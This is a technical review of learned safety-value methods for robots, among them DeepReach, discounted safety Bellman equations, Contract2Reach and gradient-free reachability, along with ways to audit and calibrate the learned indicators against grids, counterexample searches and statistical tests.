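Shinde and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that has to push its way past bottles of unknown weight without tipping any of them by more than 18 degrees. They gave each bottle its own Gaussian process, based on the arm's position relative to that bottle, and used the worst result. A single process over the positions of the arm and every bottle would need new data whenever a bottle moved. Using separate processes also keeps each calculation small, but it assumes that the bottles don't knock into one another.

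In 55 trials, the version that did not account for noise tipped a bottle too far in 28. The version that accounted for noise did so in two, and the arm got past the bottles in 45. When the program was set to assume slightly more noise, it never tipped a bottle too far and succeeded in 42 trials.

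## Simulation experiments with learned worst-case margins

A safety critic does not distinguish a robot that stops 5 cm short of a wall from one that stops 5 m short, because neither has failed. Their margins to the failure set differ, so a network that learns the safety value can learn from every state, even on runs without a crash. The safety value is the smallest margin on the whole path ahead under the best available actions, which makes it harder to learn than the present margin.

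Two methods, published in 2019 and 2021, started most of the current work. The newer one stays closer to the grid calculation.

### DeepReach

In DeepReach (2021), Bansal and Tomlin replaced the grid in the Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) calculation with a neural network. A grid solver estimates the slope of V from neighbouring cells. A network is a formula, so a program can calculate its slope at any point, with no cells to store. With g(x) as the present margin, τ as the horizon and N as the network's output, the safety value takes the form

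V(x, τ) = g(x) + τ N(x, τ)

At a horizon of zero, the second term vanishes, so V equals the present margin whatever the network outputs. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The program draws states at random, puts V and its slopes into the HJ equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch between the two sides. It starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them.

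A small mismatch doesn't guarantee a correct value. For example, a simpler equation of the same family describes a function on the line from 0 to 1 that is zero at both ends and has a slope of +1 or −1 everywhere except at kinks. The correct solution is the distance to the nearest end, which has a single peak in the middle. But a zigzag with a hundred peaks also shows no mismatch at randomly drawn points, because they almost never land on a kink.

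Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Contract2Reach* that the original DeepReach labelled nearly every state of a simulated, vertically moving drone as safe, but 81 per cent of the states it labelled safe ended in failure.

### The discounted safety Bellman equation

Fisac and colleagues had made the safety value learnable by reinforcement learning in 2019. Their starting point is a recursion like the one for the Hazard Indicator:

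V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. The smallest margin on the path is either the current one or the smallest from s′ onwards. As with a safety critic, s′ can come from recorded moves.

The equation has too many solutions. If no margin is below −1 m, a network that outputs −5 for every state satisfies the equation exactly, because min{g(s), −5} is always −5. The same is true of a network that always outputs −6, and training could converge to either.

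An update is a *contraction* if it shrinks the largest difference between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has a single solution, and repeating the update leads to that solution from any starting guess. The update above isn't a contraction, because the guesses −5 and −6 are still 1 apart after it.

Fisac and colleagues repaired this by mixing the present margin into the update, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, explain:

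V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the guesses −5 and −6 are 0.9 apart after one update and 0.81 apart after two. But the solution no longer equals the safety value. For example, a robot without brakes rolls towards a wall at 1 m per step and has a margin of −1 m once it has crashed. It will crash from anywhere on the track, so its safety value is −1 everywhere. The discounted equation gives −0.71 at 1 m from the wall but +0.31 at 4 m, which is a false-safe error.

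The distortion is always in this direction, because the present margin is never smaller than the minimum it is mixed with. Raising γ to 0.99 moves the first positive score out to 13 m. It also slows learning, since halving the difference between two guesses takes 69 updates instead of 7. In practice, programs raise γ towards 1 during training.

### Discounting that keeps the sign

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, remove the false positive scores by discounting differently. They build on a value function by Choi and colleagues, in which each future margin is multiplied by a factor that shrinks with time. For a robot avoiding failure, the recursion in discrete steps is

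V(s) = min{ g(s), γ maxₐ V(s′) }

Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For the robot without brakes, with γ = 0.9, the two equations compare as follows.

| Distance to the wall | Safety value | Fisac and colleagues | El-Hajj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | −1 | −0.71 | −0.81 |
| 4 m | −1 | +0.31 | −0.59 |
| 13 m | −1 | +6.06 | −0.23 |
| 50 m | −1 | +41.04 | −0.005 |

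El-Hajj and colleagues prove that their update is a contraction and that its only solution also solves the corresponding HJ equation. Their proof is for a robot that has to reach a target, and they note that avoiding failure works the same way. In numerical tests, their results closely matched HJ solutions, and the boundaries between positive and negative values lined up.

The sign is exact in theory, but a network has to be very accurate to reproduce it. At 50 m the correct score is −0.005, so an error of 0.01 could turn it positive. Over an unlimited horizon, the positive margins of safe states also shrink towards zero as the discount accumulates, so every state from which the robot can stay safe forever scores exactly zero, regardless of how much room the robot has.

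### Looking further ahead with a humanoid

One-step updates are also slow because information about a fall moves back only one step per update. At 50 decisions a second, learning to warn of a fall two seconds ahead takes at least 100 updates. Learning from complete runs would solve this, but a robot in operation often has only fragments of runs.

Chen and colleagues let the program look several steps ahead within a fragment. It draws a random number of steps n, takes the smallest margin recorded over those steps, and compares it with the network's estimate at the end. The parameter λ sets the average n to 1/(1 − λ), or 100 for λ = 0.99, before n is capped at 200. With probability 1 − δⁿ, the program uses only the recorded margins, which makes the update a contraction. With λ and δ both at 0.99 and no cap, each update at least halves the difference between two guesses.

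Ignoring the estimate also means ignoring any failure after the n steps, so the exact solution can overstate but never understate the margin, as with Fisac and colleagues' discounting. Chen and colleagues prove that the error disappears as λ approaches 1.

Their value applies to one fixed controller, with no maximum over actions, so it is easier to find than the best possible margin. A negative value means that this controller will fail, even if a better one could recover.

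The test robot was a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 joints. It walked on flat ground, on rough ground, and on flat ground while balls flew at it. Failures included tilting by more than 45 degrees, sinking too low or getting hit. The baseline was Fisac and colleagues' equation for the same fixed controller. In the table, "warning time" is the time from the first warning to the failure, divided by the time from the start of the run to the failure. "Missed danger" is the share of states labelled safe, out of all those from which the robot went on to fail.

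| Task | Inputs | Warning time, λ = 0.99 | Warning time, baseline | Missed danger, λ = 0.99 | Missed danger, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 123 | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Rough ground | 310 | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Flying balls | 129 | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |

A monitor that warned constantly would score perfectly on both measures, since neither counts false alarms. The mean squared error of the margin is a better check for this problem. It fell from 1.04 to 0.09 on flat ground, but only from 0.18 to 0.13 with flying balls.

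With λ at zero, the new method looks only one step ahead and does almost as badly as the baseline, with a warning time of 26 per cent on flat ground. The baseline's poor results are therefore more likely due to slow one-step learning than to distortion from discounting. The simulated comparison stopped after 2,000 training steps, so it doesn't show how well the one-step methods would do with more training.

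Chen and colleagues then pushed a real G1 robot with 29 joints and threw balls at it. The networks, trained in simulation, scored the recordings afterwards and did not control the robot. With λ at 0.99, the missed-danger rate was 20 per cent for pushes and 31 per cent for balls, far above the rates in simulation. The baseline's rates were 45 per cent for pushes and 72 per cent for balls. For pushes, a λ of 0.5 did slightly better than 0.99, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy sensors that make the distant future harder to predict.

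The hardware comparison wasn't quite even, because the new method's training included extra terms that the baseline's lacked, including one that rewarded getting the sign right. The version with λ set to zero is probably a fairer comparison. It missed 32 per cent of the danger for pushes and 54 per cent for balls. Looking further ahead still helps when measured against that version, but by less than in the headline figures.

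### Training on the edge of the safe set

Most randomly chosen states are clearly safe or clearly doomed, so they provide little information about the boundary between the two. Dallas and colleagues instead generate training states on that boundary.

For the braking robot, the edge consists of the states from which full braking stops the robot just as it touches the wall. Working backwards from that stop, with braking of 2 m/s², gives a gap to the wall of 0.25 m at 1 m/s, 1 m at 2 m/s and 2.25 m at 3 m/s. The safety value is zero in all these states.

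A car on a track needs a longer calculation:

1. Find states in which the car touches the edge of the track while moving parallel to it, so that it grazes the edge without crossing.
2. Use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory, to work out the best control at each earlier moment.
3. Run the car's equations backwards in time and add the states along the way to DeepReach's training data.

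The simulated race car had eight state variables, including its position on the track, speed, rate of turn and steering angle. The baseline replaced the calculated states with states spread uniformly around the track edge. After 30,000 epochs, or rounds of training, using the calculated states reduced the failure rate from 66 to 30 per cent for networks with two hidden layers, but only from 50 to 45 per cent for networks with three. Longer training lowered the failure rate to 8 per cent and narrowed the advantage. The calculated states also helped over longer horizons, where, with three layers and 70,000 epochs, they reduced the failure rate from 35 to 16 per cent at 4.5 s and from 47 to 36 per cent at 6 s.

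Dallas and colleagues also measured the overlap between the learned safe set and a reference set, as the volume the two share divided by the volume they cover together. The score rose from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller networks after 30,000 epochs, and from 0.72 to 0.75 for the larger ones after 70,000. The exact safe set is unknown, so the reference came from a DeepReach network trained for 300,000 epochs. The comparison can't reveal errors that persist in DeepReach however long it trains.

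They then put the filter in a full-sized car and had a driver race it around an oval with turns of 12 m radius. The filter took about 3 ms per calculation, cut the speed from 13.5 m/s on the straights to 9.7 m/s at the turns, and corrected the steering by up to 34 degrees. The car stayed within the track edges. In a simulation of one turn without the filter, the driver's commands took the car off the track, although the simulation used the same vehicle model as the filter.

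### Contract2Reach and the learning rate

Even with better samples, training can be unstable, because the outcome can depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network. In Lee and colleagues' test with 40 state variables, the original DeepReach came close to the right set at some learning rates and failed completely at others. Its overlap score averaged 0.52 across learning rates, with a standard deviation of 0.48.

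Contract2Reach gets a contraction without discounting. It divides the horizon into slices of length Δt and trains a separate set of network weights for each, starting from the known margins at horizon zero. In each slice, the value satisfies

V(x, τ) = min{ g(x), (1 − β) V(x, τ − Δt) + β maxᵤ V(x + f(x, u) Δs, τ) }

where f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under control u, Δs is a short time for which the robot moves, and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The value at τ − Δt is already known from the previous slice. Only the last term contains the unknown value, and its weight β is below 1, so the update is a contraction.

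This also changes the answer slightly. The equation treats the robot as if each update randomly either advanced the clock by Δt or moved the robot for Δs. The clock and the motion advance at the same rate on average, but over 1 s, with Δt and Δs both at 10 ms, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.14 s. Lee and colleagues prove that the error vanishes as both steps shrink, and leave the effect of particular step sizes to future work. Shrinking Δs alone pushes β towards 1 and weakens the contraction.

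The program also simulates the robot from each training state and uses the lower of the two resulting estimates, so errors are more likely to be cautious. Lee and colleagues compared the method with the original DeepReach, a version that adds simulated trajectories from model predictive control (MPC), and Steer2Reach, another 2026 method. The table shows each method's results at its best learning rate. A false-safe state is one that the network labels safe but from which the robot fails.

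| Method | Vertical drone, false-safe | 13-variable quadrotor, false-safe | 40-variable system, false-safe | 40-variable system, wrong number of boundary curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReach | 81.38% | 3.71% | 6.60% | 58% |
| DeepReach with MPC | 1.41% | 0.14% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Steer2Reach | 2.58% | 0.20% | 2.53% | 62% |
| Contract2Reach | 0.06% | 0.24% | 3.04% | 27% |

For the last column, Lee and colleagues drew the boundary of the safe set on 100 two-dimensional slices through the 40-dimensional space and counted the slices on which it had the wrong number of curves. DeepReach with MPC has a twelfth of Contract2Reach's false-safe rate on this system, but its boundary has the wrong number of curves on far more slices. The slices occupy a negligible part of the space, so errors there hardly affect the false-safe rate.

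The claim that Contract2Reach is stable across learning rates is best supported on the two smaller systems, where its overlap score varied by only 0.001. On the 40-variable system, its score varied by 0.031, compared with 0.004 for DeepReach with MPC, although Contract2Reach's boundary moved less.

The overlap score here compares the states that the network labels safe with those that its own controller keeps safe. A poor controller can therefore get a high score if the network correctly predicts its failures.

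### Learning without slopes

DeepReach needs accurate slopes of the safety value because the HJ equation contains them. A smooth network tends to produce ripples where the safety value has kinks, such as near the corner of a doorway. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids slopes by using the fact that the best emergency action is often an extreme one, such as full braking or full steering lock.

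For each control, the program tries the highest and lowest settings, looks up the value of each resulting state, and picks the better setting. A quadrotor with four controls needs eight evaluations per state. If there is an imagined opponent, the program picks the opponent's extreme disturbances in the same way. A second network learns to imitate these choices.

The method uses the recursion without a discount. It doesn't need a contraction because it works backwards from horizon zero, where the value must equal the present margin, so a constant output of −5 would fail there. The program trains on one window of time at a time and freezes each finished window before starting the next.

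A robot restricted to extreme actions may fall off a narrow ridge where a small correction would have saved it. Feng and colleagues prove that, without an opponent, this disadvantage disappears as the time step shrinks. In one of their tests, however, the success rate was 82 per cent with 25 ms steps, 99.7 per cent with 50 ms, 93 per cent with 75 ms and almost 100 per cent with 125 ms. They call the method relatively insensitive to the step size, but an engineer would still have to try several step sizes.

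In this test, which has ten state variables, two cars start at opposite ends of a road and must pass a stranded vehicle within eight seconds, so one has to give way early. In a 13-variable test, a quadrotor must fly through a gate while staying within limits on its speed and rotation. The remaining tests use a system of 40 or 80 variables with a known solution. The baselines were DeepReach with MPC, and reinforcement learning (RARL for the two cars and ISAACS for the other tests).

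| Test | Variables | Measure | Feng and colleagues | DeepReach with MPC | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars | 10 | Success | 99.7% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Quadrotor and gate | 13 | Success | 4.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Publisher and subscribers | 40 | False positives | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.3% |
| Publisher and subscribers | 80 | False positives | 2.1% | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The quadrotor's 4.8 per cent is better than it looks, because failure is unavoidable from most random starting states, for instance because gravity soon pulls the drone beyond its speed limit. Feng and colleagues also checked the learned safe sets statistically. For the quadrotor, they could certify 3.65 per cent of the whole state space as having a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, but they could certify none of it with either rival method.

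Success in the two-car test depended heavily on training in windows, and fell to 9 per cent with a single network for the whole horizon.

In a four-variable test in which a robot avoids a pursuing human, the method gave 206 false-safe readings in 20,000 runs, compared with 1,569 for an established grid solver. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical artefacts in the grid solution, so a grid isn't always a reliable reference, even in four dimensions.

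### What 80 dimensions means

The 80-variable system consists of one "publisher" that nobody controls and 79 "subscribers", each with a control of its own. The goal is to bring the whole system into a target region, and there is no opponent. The publisher influences the subscribers, but they don't influence one another. If x₀ is the publisher's state and x₁ to x₇₉ are the subscribers' states, the system is in the target when

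(x₀² + x₁²) + (x₀² + x₂²) + … + (x₀² + x₇₉²) ≤ 79 × 0.0625

Each bracket contains the publisher and one subscriber, and all subscribers obey the same equation. The 80-dimensional problem is therefore 79 copies of a two-dimensional one, linked by a sum and a shared arrival time. A 100-by-100-point grid, which takes 80 kB, covers one copy. This structure gives the benchmark its known solution and makes it useful for checking whether a network can handle 80 inputs accurately.

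A robot's body can't be divided into independent parts like this. When a humanoid bends one knee, the load on its other joints changes, and the best action for the hip depends on what the arms are doing. Separate calculations go wrong in such cases, as they did in the corner example, where a drone had to share its braking between two walls.

Random test states make the benchmark even easier. If every variable is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the average of the 79 squared subscriber states is nearly always between 0.27 and 0.40. The test states then differ mainly in the publisher's state, so a network that has learned little about individual subscribers could still score well.

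The results suggest that the number of variables is a poor measure of difficulty. DeepReach with MPC matched Feng and colleagues' method with 80 variables but failed almost completely in their 10-variable test. It had an overlap score of 0.998 on Lee and colleagues' 13-variable quadrotor, but on Feng and colleagues' 13-variable quadrotor it missed 78 per cent of the states from which its own controller succeeded.

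The 13-variable quadrotor is the largest tightly coupled system in these experiments for which a network was trained to find the best possible actions. Chen and colleagues' humanoid has many more variables, but its network was only trained to predict what one fixed controller would do.

### A racing car with 16,000 inputs

Feng and colleagues' other example with a large number of inputs is a simulated model racing car that must avoid the track's boundaries at up to 10 m/s. The network receives an overhead image of 128 by 128 pixels, the car's speed, rate of turn, sideslip and steering angle, and a setting for the strength of disturbances, for a total of more than 16,000 inputs. However, the pixels depend only on the track and on the car's position, heading and speed, so about seven variables describe the car on a given track. The images let one network work on many tracks, which a network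 given only coordinates could not do.

The network trained on 20 tracks in about an hour. Feng and colleagues then used it to filter the commands of a controller they had deliberately tuned poorly, in 50 trials of 40 seconds each. The filtered car never crashed on the training tracks or on three new ones. Without the filter, it crashed in 56 per cent of trials on the training tracks and 48 per cent on the new ones. Fifty trials without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6 per cent.

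After further training on smaller tracks, the network filtered the commands of a physical radio-controlled car on a track it had not been trained on. The car completed ten laps without a collision at an average of 1.07 m/s. Without the filter, it hit the boundaries three times in the first lap. The filter had to work despite a delay of about 50 ms, during which the car travels 7.5 cm at its top speed of 1.5 m/s.

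A laptop beside the track drew the overhead images from a map made during a slow first lap and from the car's position, which a motion-capture system measured. Feng and colleagues had tried using the car's laser scanner for positioning, but its estimates drifted too far at higher speeds.

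## Audits of learned indicators

A network can have a tiny average error and still fail as a safety filter. Suppose a network predicts the safety value of the braking robot, which needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s, for every gap up to 10 m. Its output is exact except for gaps between 0.95 and 1.05 m, where it is 5 cm too high. The average error is half a millimetre, but a filter that brakes when the output reaches zero brakes at 0.95 m instead of 1 m, and the robot hits the wall at 0.45 m/s on every approach.

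The states between 0.95 and 1 m are false-safe. They make up only 0.5 per cent of the range, but the robot passes through them every time because the filter does not override the controller until the robot reaches the edge of the safe set. An audit therefore has to check the labels near that edge.

Published error rates also use different denominators. Suppose 10,000 of a million test states are doomed and a network labels 1,000 of them safe. Those errors are 0.1 per cent of the states labelled safe, but 10 per cent of the doomed states. Lee and colleagues divided by the states labelled safe, while Chen and colleagues divided by the doomed states, so their figures can't be compared.

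### Comparison with a grid

With three or four state variables, an auditor can compute the safety value on a grid and count the states that the network labels wrongly. Jang and Xiao (2026) checked a network for a simulated car this way in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*. Because the grid also has errors, they counted a state as false-safe only if the network labelled it safe and its grid value was unsafe by more than 0.02 map units, a quarter of the radius of the smallest obstacle. A car steered by the grid solution itself collided in 0.09 per cent of runs.

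They therefore also started the car in states labelled safe, let the network's controller steer, and counted collisions. This check needs no grid, so it works in any number of dimensions. A collision shows that either the label or the controller was wrong, and either error can cause a filter that relies on both to fail.

### Searching for counterexamples

An auditor can also look for states that break a rule the indicator should obey. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, use two rules for a robot with a fixed backup controller:

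1. No state labelled safe is a failure.
2. From every state labelled safe, the backup controller's next state is also labelled safe.

If both rules hold everywhere, a robot that starts in a state labelled safe can never fail, because every step takes it to another state labelled safe. If any state breaks the second rule, the proof no longer holds, though that state may not be dangerous.

The usual search for violations starts from some state and moves in whichever direction makes the violation worse, so it explores only the neighbourhood of its starting points. Clement and colleagues instead sample the whole state space, use decision trees to find box-shaped regions that contain violations, and retrain the network on examples from those regions. When the search stops finding violations, they run a verifier, a program that covers every possible state by case analysis. It proves that the rules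 hold, returns a counterexample, or sometimes reaches no verdict.

The table gives the share of truly safe states that are in the proven set, and the total computing time. A state is truly safe if the backup controller survives 100 simulated steps from it.

| Task | State variables | Local search | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9%, 4 min | 97.4%, 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3%, 97 min | 94.6%, 21 min |
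| Race car | 4 | none within 150 min | 61.6%, 29 min |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9%, 139 min | 45.0%, 33 min |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0%, 133 min | 69.9%, 29 min |

On the robot arm, the region search needed seven verifier runs on average, so about six times per training run the verifier failed to certify the network after the search had found no counterexamples. Finding no counterexample in a search is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

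The proof covers a neural network's approximation of the robot's motion, so it applies to the real robot only to the extent that the robot moves in the same way. In a more realistic simulation of the race car, with steering delay and disturbances, the car collided in none of five runs with the certified filter and in four of five with the backup controller alone. The backup controller should never collide if the car starts in the proven set and moves as modelled, so at least one of those conditions failed. The filter could also brake, which the certificate doesn't cover, and braking may partly explain the lack of collisions. Five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 45 per cent.

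### Statistical tests on sampled states

A statistical test gives up proof in exchange for a method that works in any dimension. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, proceed as follows:

1. Fix the network, its controller and the threshold above which a state counts as safe.
2. Draw N states at random, independently of each other, from those labelled safe.
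3. Simulate the robot from each state under the network's controller, and count the k runs that fail.
4. Choose β, the acceptable chance of having drawn an unrepresentative sample.
5. Find the smallest ε that satisfies the inequality below. With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the states labelled safe are unsafe.

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i states out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true share of failures were ε. If no run fails, only the term (1 − ε)ᴺ remains. For ε = 1 in 1,000 and β = 1 in a million,

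N ≥ ln(1,000,000) / −ln(0.999) = 13.816 / 0.0010005 ≈ 13,809

About 13,800 states without a violation support a violation probability under 1 in 1,000, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶. If one run fails, the same assurance takes about 16,700 states. Lowering β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹⁶ raises N only to about 36,800, but lowering ε from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 multiplies N by ten.

Lin and Bansal derive the inequality in two ways. *Scenario optimisation* treats each sampled state as a constraint and bounds how often a solution that satisfies all but k of them will violate a new one. *Conformal prediction* ranks the sampled runs by how badly they went. A run from a new state drawn from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so after 13,809 runs without a failure, its chance of failing is at most 1 in 13,810, averaged over all the samples the auditor might have drawn. The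 limit of 1 in 1,000 is weaker because it has to hold for nearly every such sample.

Lin and Bansal tested a DeepReach network on 3,684,118 states of a simulation with nine state variables, in which three cars must avoid each other. Allowing no failures gave a safe set with an assurance of 99.999 per cent. Allowing some failures lowered the assurance to 99.974 per cent but enlarged the set by 45 per cent. They also retrained networks on the simulated outcomes, with a heavier penalty for errors in the unsafe direction. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network had no usable safe set at 99.99 per cent assurance, while the retrained network had one covering 19 per cent of the volume tested.

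The test does not give a failure rate per hour. A robot that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72,000 an hour. If each decision were an independent draw from the tested states, a false-safe share of 1 in 1,000 would produce 72 false-safe readings an hour. But consecutive states are only 50 ms apart, so a robot may go weeks without a false-safe reading and then have hundreds in a row. Even with independent draws, showing a rate below one false-safe reading per 1,000 hours would take about a billion simulated runs.

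The assurance also does not apply to states drawn from another distribution. Suppose doorways make up 0.2 per cent of the sampled states and the network wrongly marks half of them as safe, giving a false-safe rate of 0.1 per cent. A robot that spends 5 per cent of its time in doorways would then get a false-safe reading 2.5 per cent of the time, 25 times the rate measured in the test. Differences between real and simulated motion have a similar effect, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

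### A network trained to err on the cautious side

Jang and Xiao (not the Jang of EigenSafe) try to control the direction of the error as well as its size. They also aim for a single network that handles every arrangement of obstacles, since DeepReach must be retrained for each one.

Their car drives at a constant 0.6 map units per second, and the network's prediction covers the next second. They cap the margin at 0.2, so any larger distance to an obstacle counts as 0.2. This never changes whether a state is safe. An obstacle more than 0.8 units away can't affect the capped value, because the car covers at most 0.6 units in that second and will still be more than 0.2 away. The network therefore needs only the obstacles in a local window around the car, and a network trained on small maps also works on large ones. It accepts up to six obstacles, represented as discs. If the window contains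 more, the program merges pairs into larger discs that cover them, which can only make the surroundings look more dangerous.

The network's output W is meant to stay at or below the true safety value. Two conditions ensure this wherever W is zero or more:

- W never exceeds the present margin.
- If the car takes the best action, W does not fall.

A car that starts with W = 0.1 and follows those actions keeps W at 0.1 or more. Its margin is always at least W, so it never gets closer than 0.1 to an obstacle. The network keeps W at or below the margin by design, apart from a slight smoothing, because it computes W by subtracting a non-negative amount from the margin. Training penalizes the network wherever W would fall, and otherwise pushes W as high as possible.

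DeepReach penalises mismatches with the Hamilton-Jacobi (HJ) equation in either direction. Jang and Xiao prove that, without disturbances, a function that starts from the correct margins and satisfies the equation at almost every point can't lie below the true value, so any error in such a function makes states look safer than they are.

They compared the network with a grid solution in twelve settings and ran 2,000 simulated drives in each of up to eight layouts per setting. Some of the results were:

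| Setting | Safe space given up | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| One obstacle | 0.3% | none |
| Four obstacles | 1.5% | none |
| Dead ends | 3.3% | none |
| Large map, 36 obstacles | 2.0% | none |
| Rectangular obstacles | 5.7% | none |
| Eight obstacles | 14.0% | 2 collisions in 48,000 runs |
| Large map, 40 obstacles, cluttered | 12.1% | false-safe states in one layout |

The measured false-safe rate was zero, within the grid's tolerance, in all nine settings where the windows held at most six obstacles. The last three rows are the crowded settings, where the program had to merge discs. About one in 100,000 grid points in those settings was false-safe, and all of these points involved merged discs larger than any in training. A simple check on disc size would have flagged them.

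Jang and Xiao's network seems to give up little safe space compared with a trivial rule that calls a state safe only if the car can't reach an obstacle in time. That rule gives up 31 per cent of the safe space with one obstacle and 84 per cent on the large map. Several rival networks gave up less than Jang and Xiao's, but they called some unsafe states safe in every layout. To compare the methods fairly, Jang and Xiao raised each one's threshold until it passed Lin and Bansal's test at 1 in 1,000. In the cluttered setting, their network then kept 90 per cent of the safe space, and the best rival kept 75 per cent.

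The competing method computes a separate value for each obstacle and takes the lowest. It fails in dead ends, much as it did for the drone flying into a corner.

The evidence is weaker for a quadrotor with ten state variables, for which no grid solution exists. Jang and Xiao compared the network with the states from which at least one of 1,027 preset control sequences avoided every obstacle. The network excluded 0.4 per cent of those states in sparse rooms and 14 per cent in dense ones, with collisions in 0.01 and 0.13 per cent of runs. Another method, PCR+ExactBC, had collisions in 0.11 and 0.49 per cent of runs. After the threshold correction, however, PCR+ExactBC labelled more states safe than the network did, 92 against 89 per cent in sparse rooms and 61 against 50 per cent in dense ones. Jang and Xiao's text mentions only the large room, where their network did better.

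They don't claim a formal guarantee. Of two million new car windows, 0.08 per cent still violated the condition that W must not fall. "Safe" also means safe for one second, without wind or slippery ground.

### Repairing a value function during operation

An audit before deployment can't cover an obstacle that appears afterwards. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, start from an approximate safety value, such as a network's output, and correct it on a grid while the robot moves. Their faster method, HJ-Patch, works as follows:

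1. Copy the approximate values to the grid, and lower them wherever the robot has detected a new obstacle.
2. Mark the cells near the edge of the safe set.
3. In each marked cell, check whether the best control can stop the value from falling under the worst permitted disturbance. If it can't, lower the value.
4. Keep the lowered cells that are near the edge marked, add their neighbours, and repeat until no marked cells remain.

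HJ-Patch can only shrink the safe set. The slower method, RefineCBF, updates the whole grid and can also enlarge the set when the robot discovers free space.

In simulation, a wheeled robot with four state variables discovered obstacles as it drove. HJ-Patch, running on a CPU, prevented a collision in nine of ten runs. In the tenth, the new values reached the filter late, which may explain the crash. RefineCBF needed a GPU to keep up. Solving the problem from scratch was too slow, though Weekly and Bayen's newer solver might be fast enough.

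On physical robots, Tonkens and colleagues compared RefineCBF with a version that was not updated when conditions changed. With RefineCBF, a quadcopter avoided a previously hidden obstacle in ten of ten trials and crossed the wind from a fan in nine of ten. The version without updates failed every time. This shows that a filter needs current information, but not that repair is the best way to use it. The robots also had ideal information, because motion capture supplied their positions, and the experimenters simulated the obstacle and wind sensors and had fitted the wind limits beforehand.

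HJ-Patch and a cautious variant of RefineCBF guarantee that the number of false-safe states never rises from one update to the next, as long as the surroundings stay the same. They can't guarantee the robot's safety during the repair, because it may already be unable to avoid a collision when the obstacle appears. Updates happened two to five times a second, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 20 to 50 cm between them.

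### Calibration of learned probabilities

A safety critic is well calibrated, in the sense used in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), if its predicted probabilities of failure match the long-run frequencies. For example, of the states it gives a 10 per cent chance of failure, about 10 per cent should lead to failure.

Auditors usually test calibration by sorting predictions into bins and measuring the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is the *expected calibration error*. It can hide large errors on a few dangerous states. If a critic gives 10 of 1,000 states a 10 per cent chance of failure but half of those 10 fail, that bin adds only 0.004 to the error. A critic that rates every state at the overall failure rate has no calibration error, even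 though it gives a cliff edge and an empty car park the same rating. Auditors therefore also report the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), which penalises a critic for failing to separate dangerous states from safe ones.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports results for collision predictions on 1,000 test examples. Temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw output by a fitted constant, lowered the calibration error from 0.072 to 0.052 and the Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079. It can't change how the examples are ranked, so the chance that a random collision example ranked above a random safe one stayed at 89 per cent.

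*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) tests safety predictors for a racing car, a cart-pole and a small "donkey car", all steered from camera images. Before recalibration, a typical predictor was overconfident when it rated a state more likely safe than not, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. Recalibration reduced the error even for long prediction horizons. The paper also computes upper limits on the remaining calibration error, which held in more than 95 per cent of cases.

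An average error of 0.05 is small enough to tell a 20 per cent risk from an 80 per cent one, but too large for a robot that must keep its risk below 1 in 1,000. Checking a rating of 1 in 1,000 to within 10 per cent takes about 100,000 runs, which is very expensive with a physical robot.

A system can be poorly calibrated even when each of its components is well calibrated. Suppose a robot's own position and a pedestrian's predicted position each have an error of 10 cm, and these errors add. If they are independent, the combined error is 14 cm. With a correlation of 0.9 it is 19 cm, and with −0.9 it is 4 cm. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (2026) reports simulations with a correlation of 0.9 and a risk threshold of 1 per cent, in which a planner that assumed independence had 12.3 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 1.7 for one that accounted for the correlation.

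### False alarms and missed dangers

Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* also tests a cautious planner that allows for any correlation. Tightening its threshold from 10 to 1 per cent cut collisions from 30.7 to 0.7 per 10,000 trials when the correlation was positive. When the correlation was negative, the same change raised the average time stopped from 11 to 19 steps, while the planner that knew the correlation stopped for fewer than nine.

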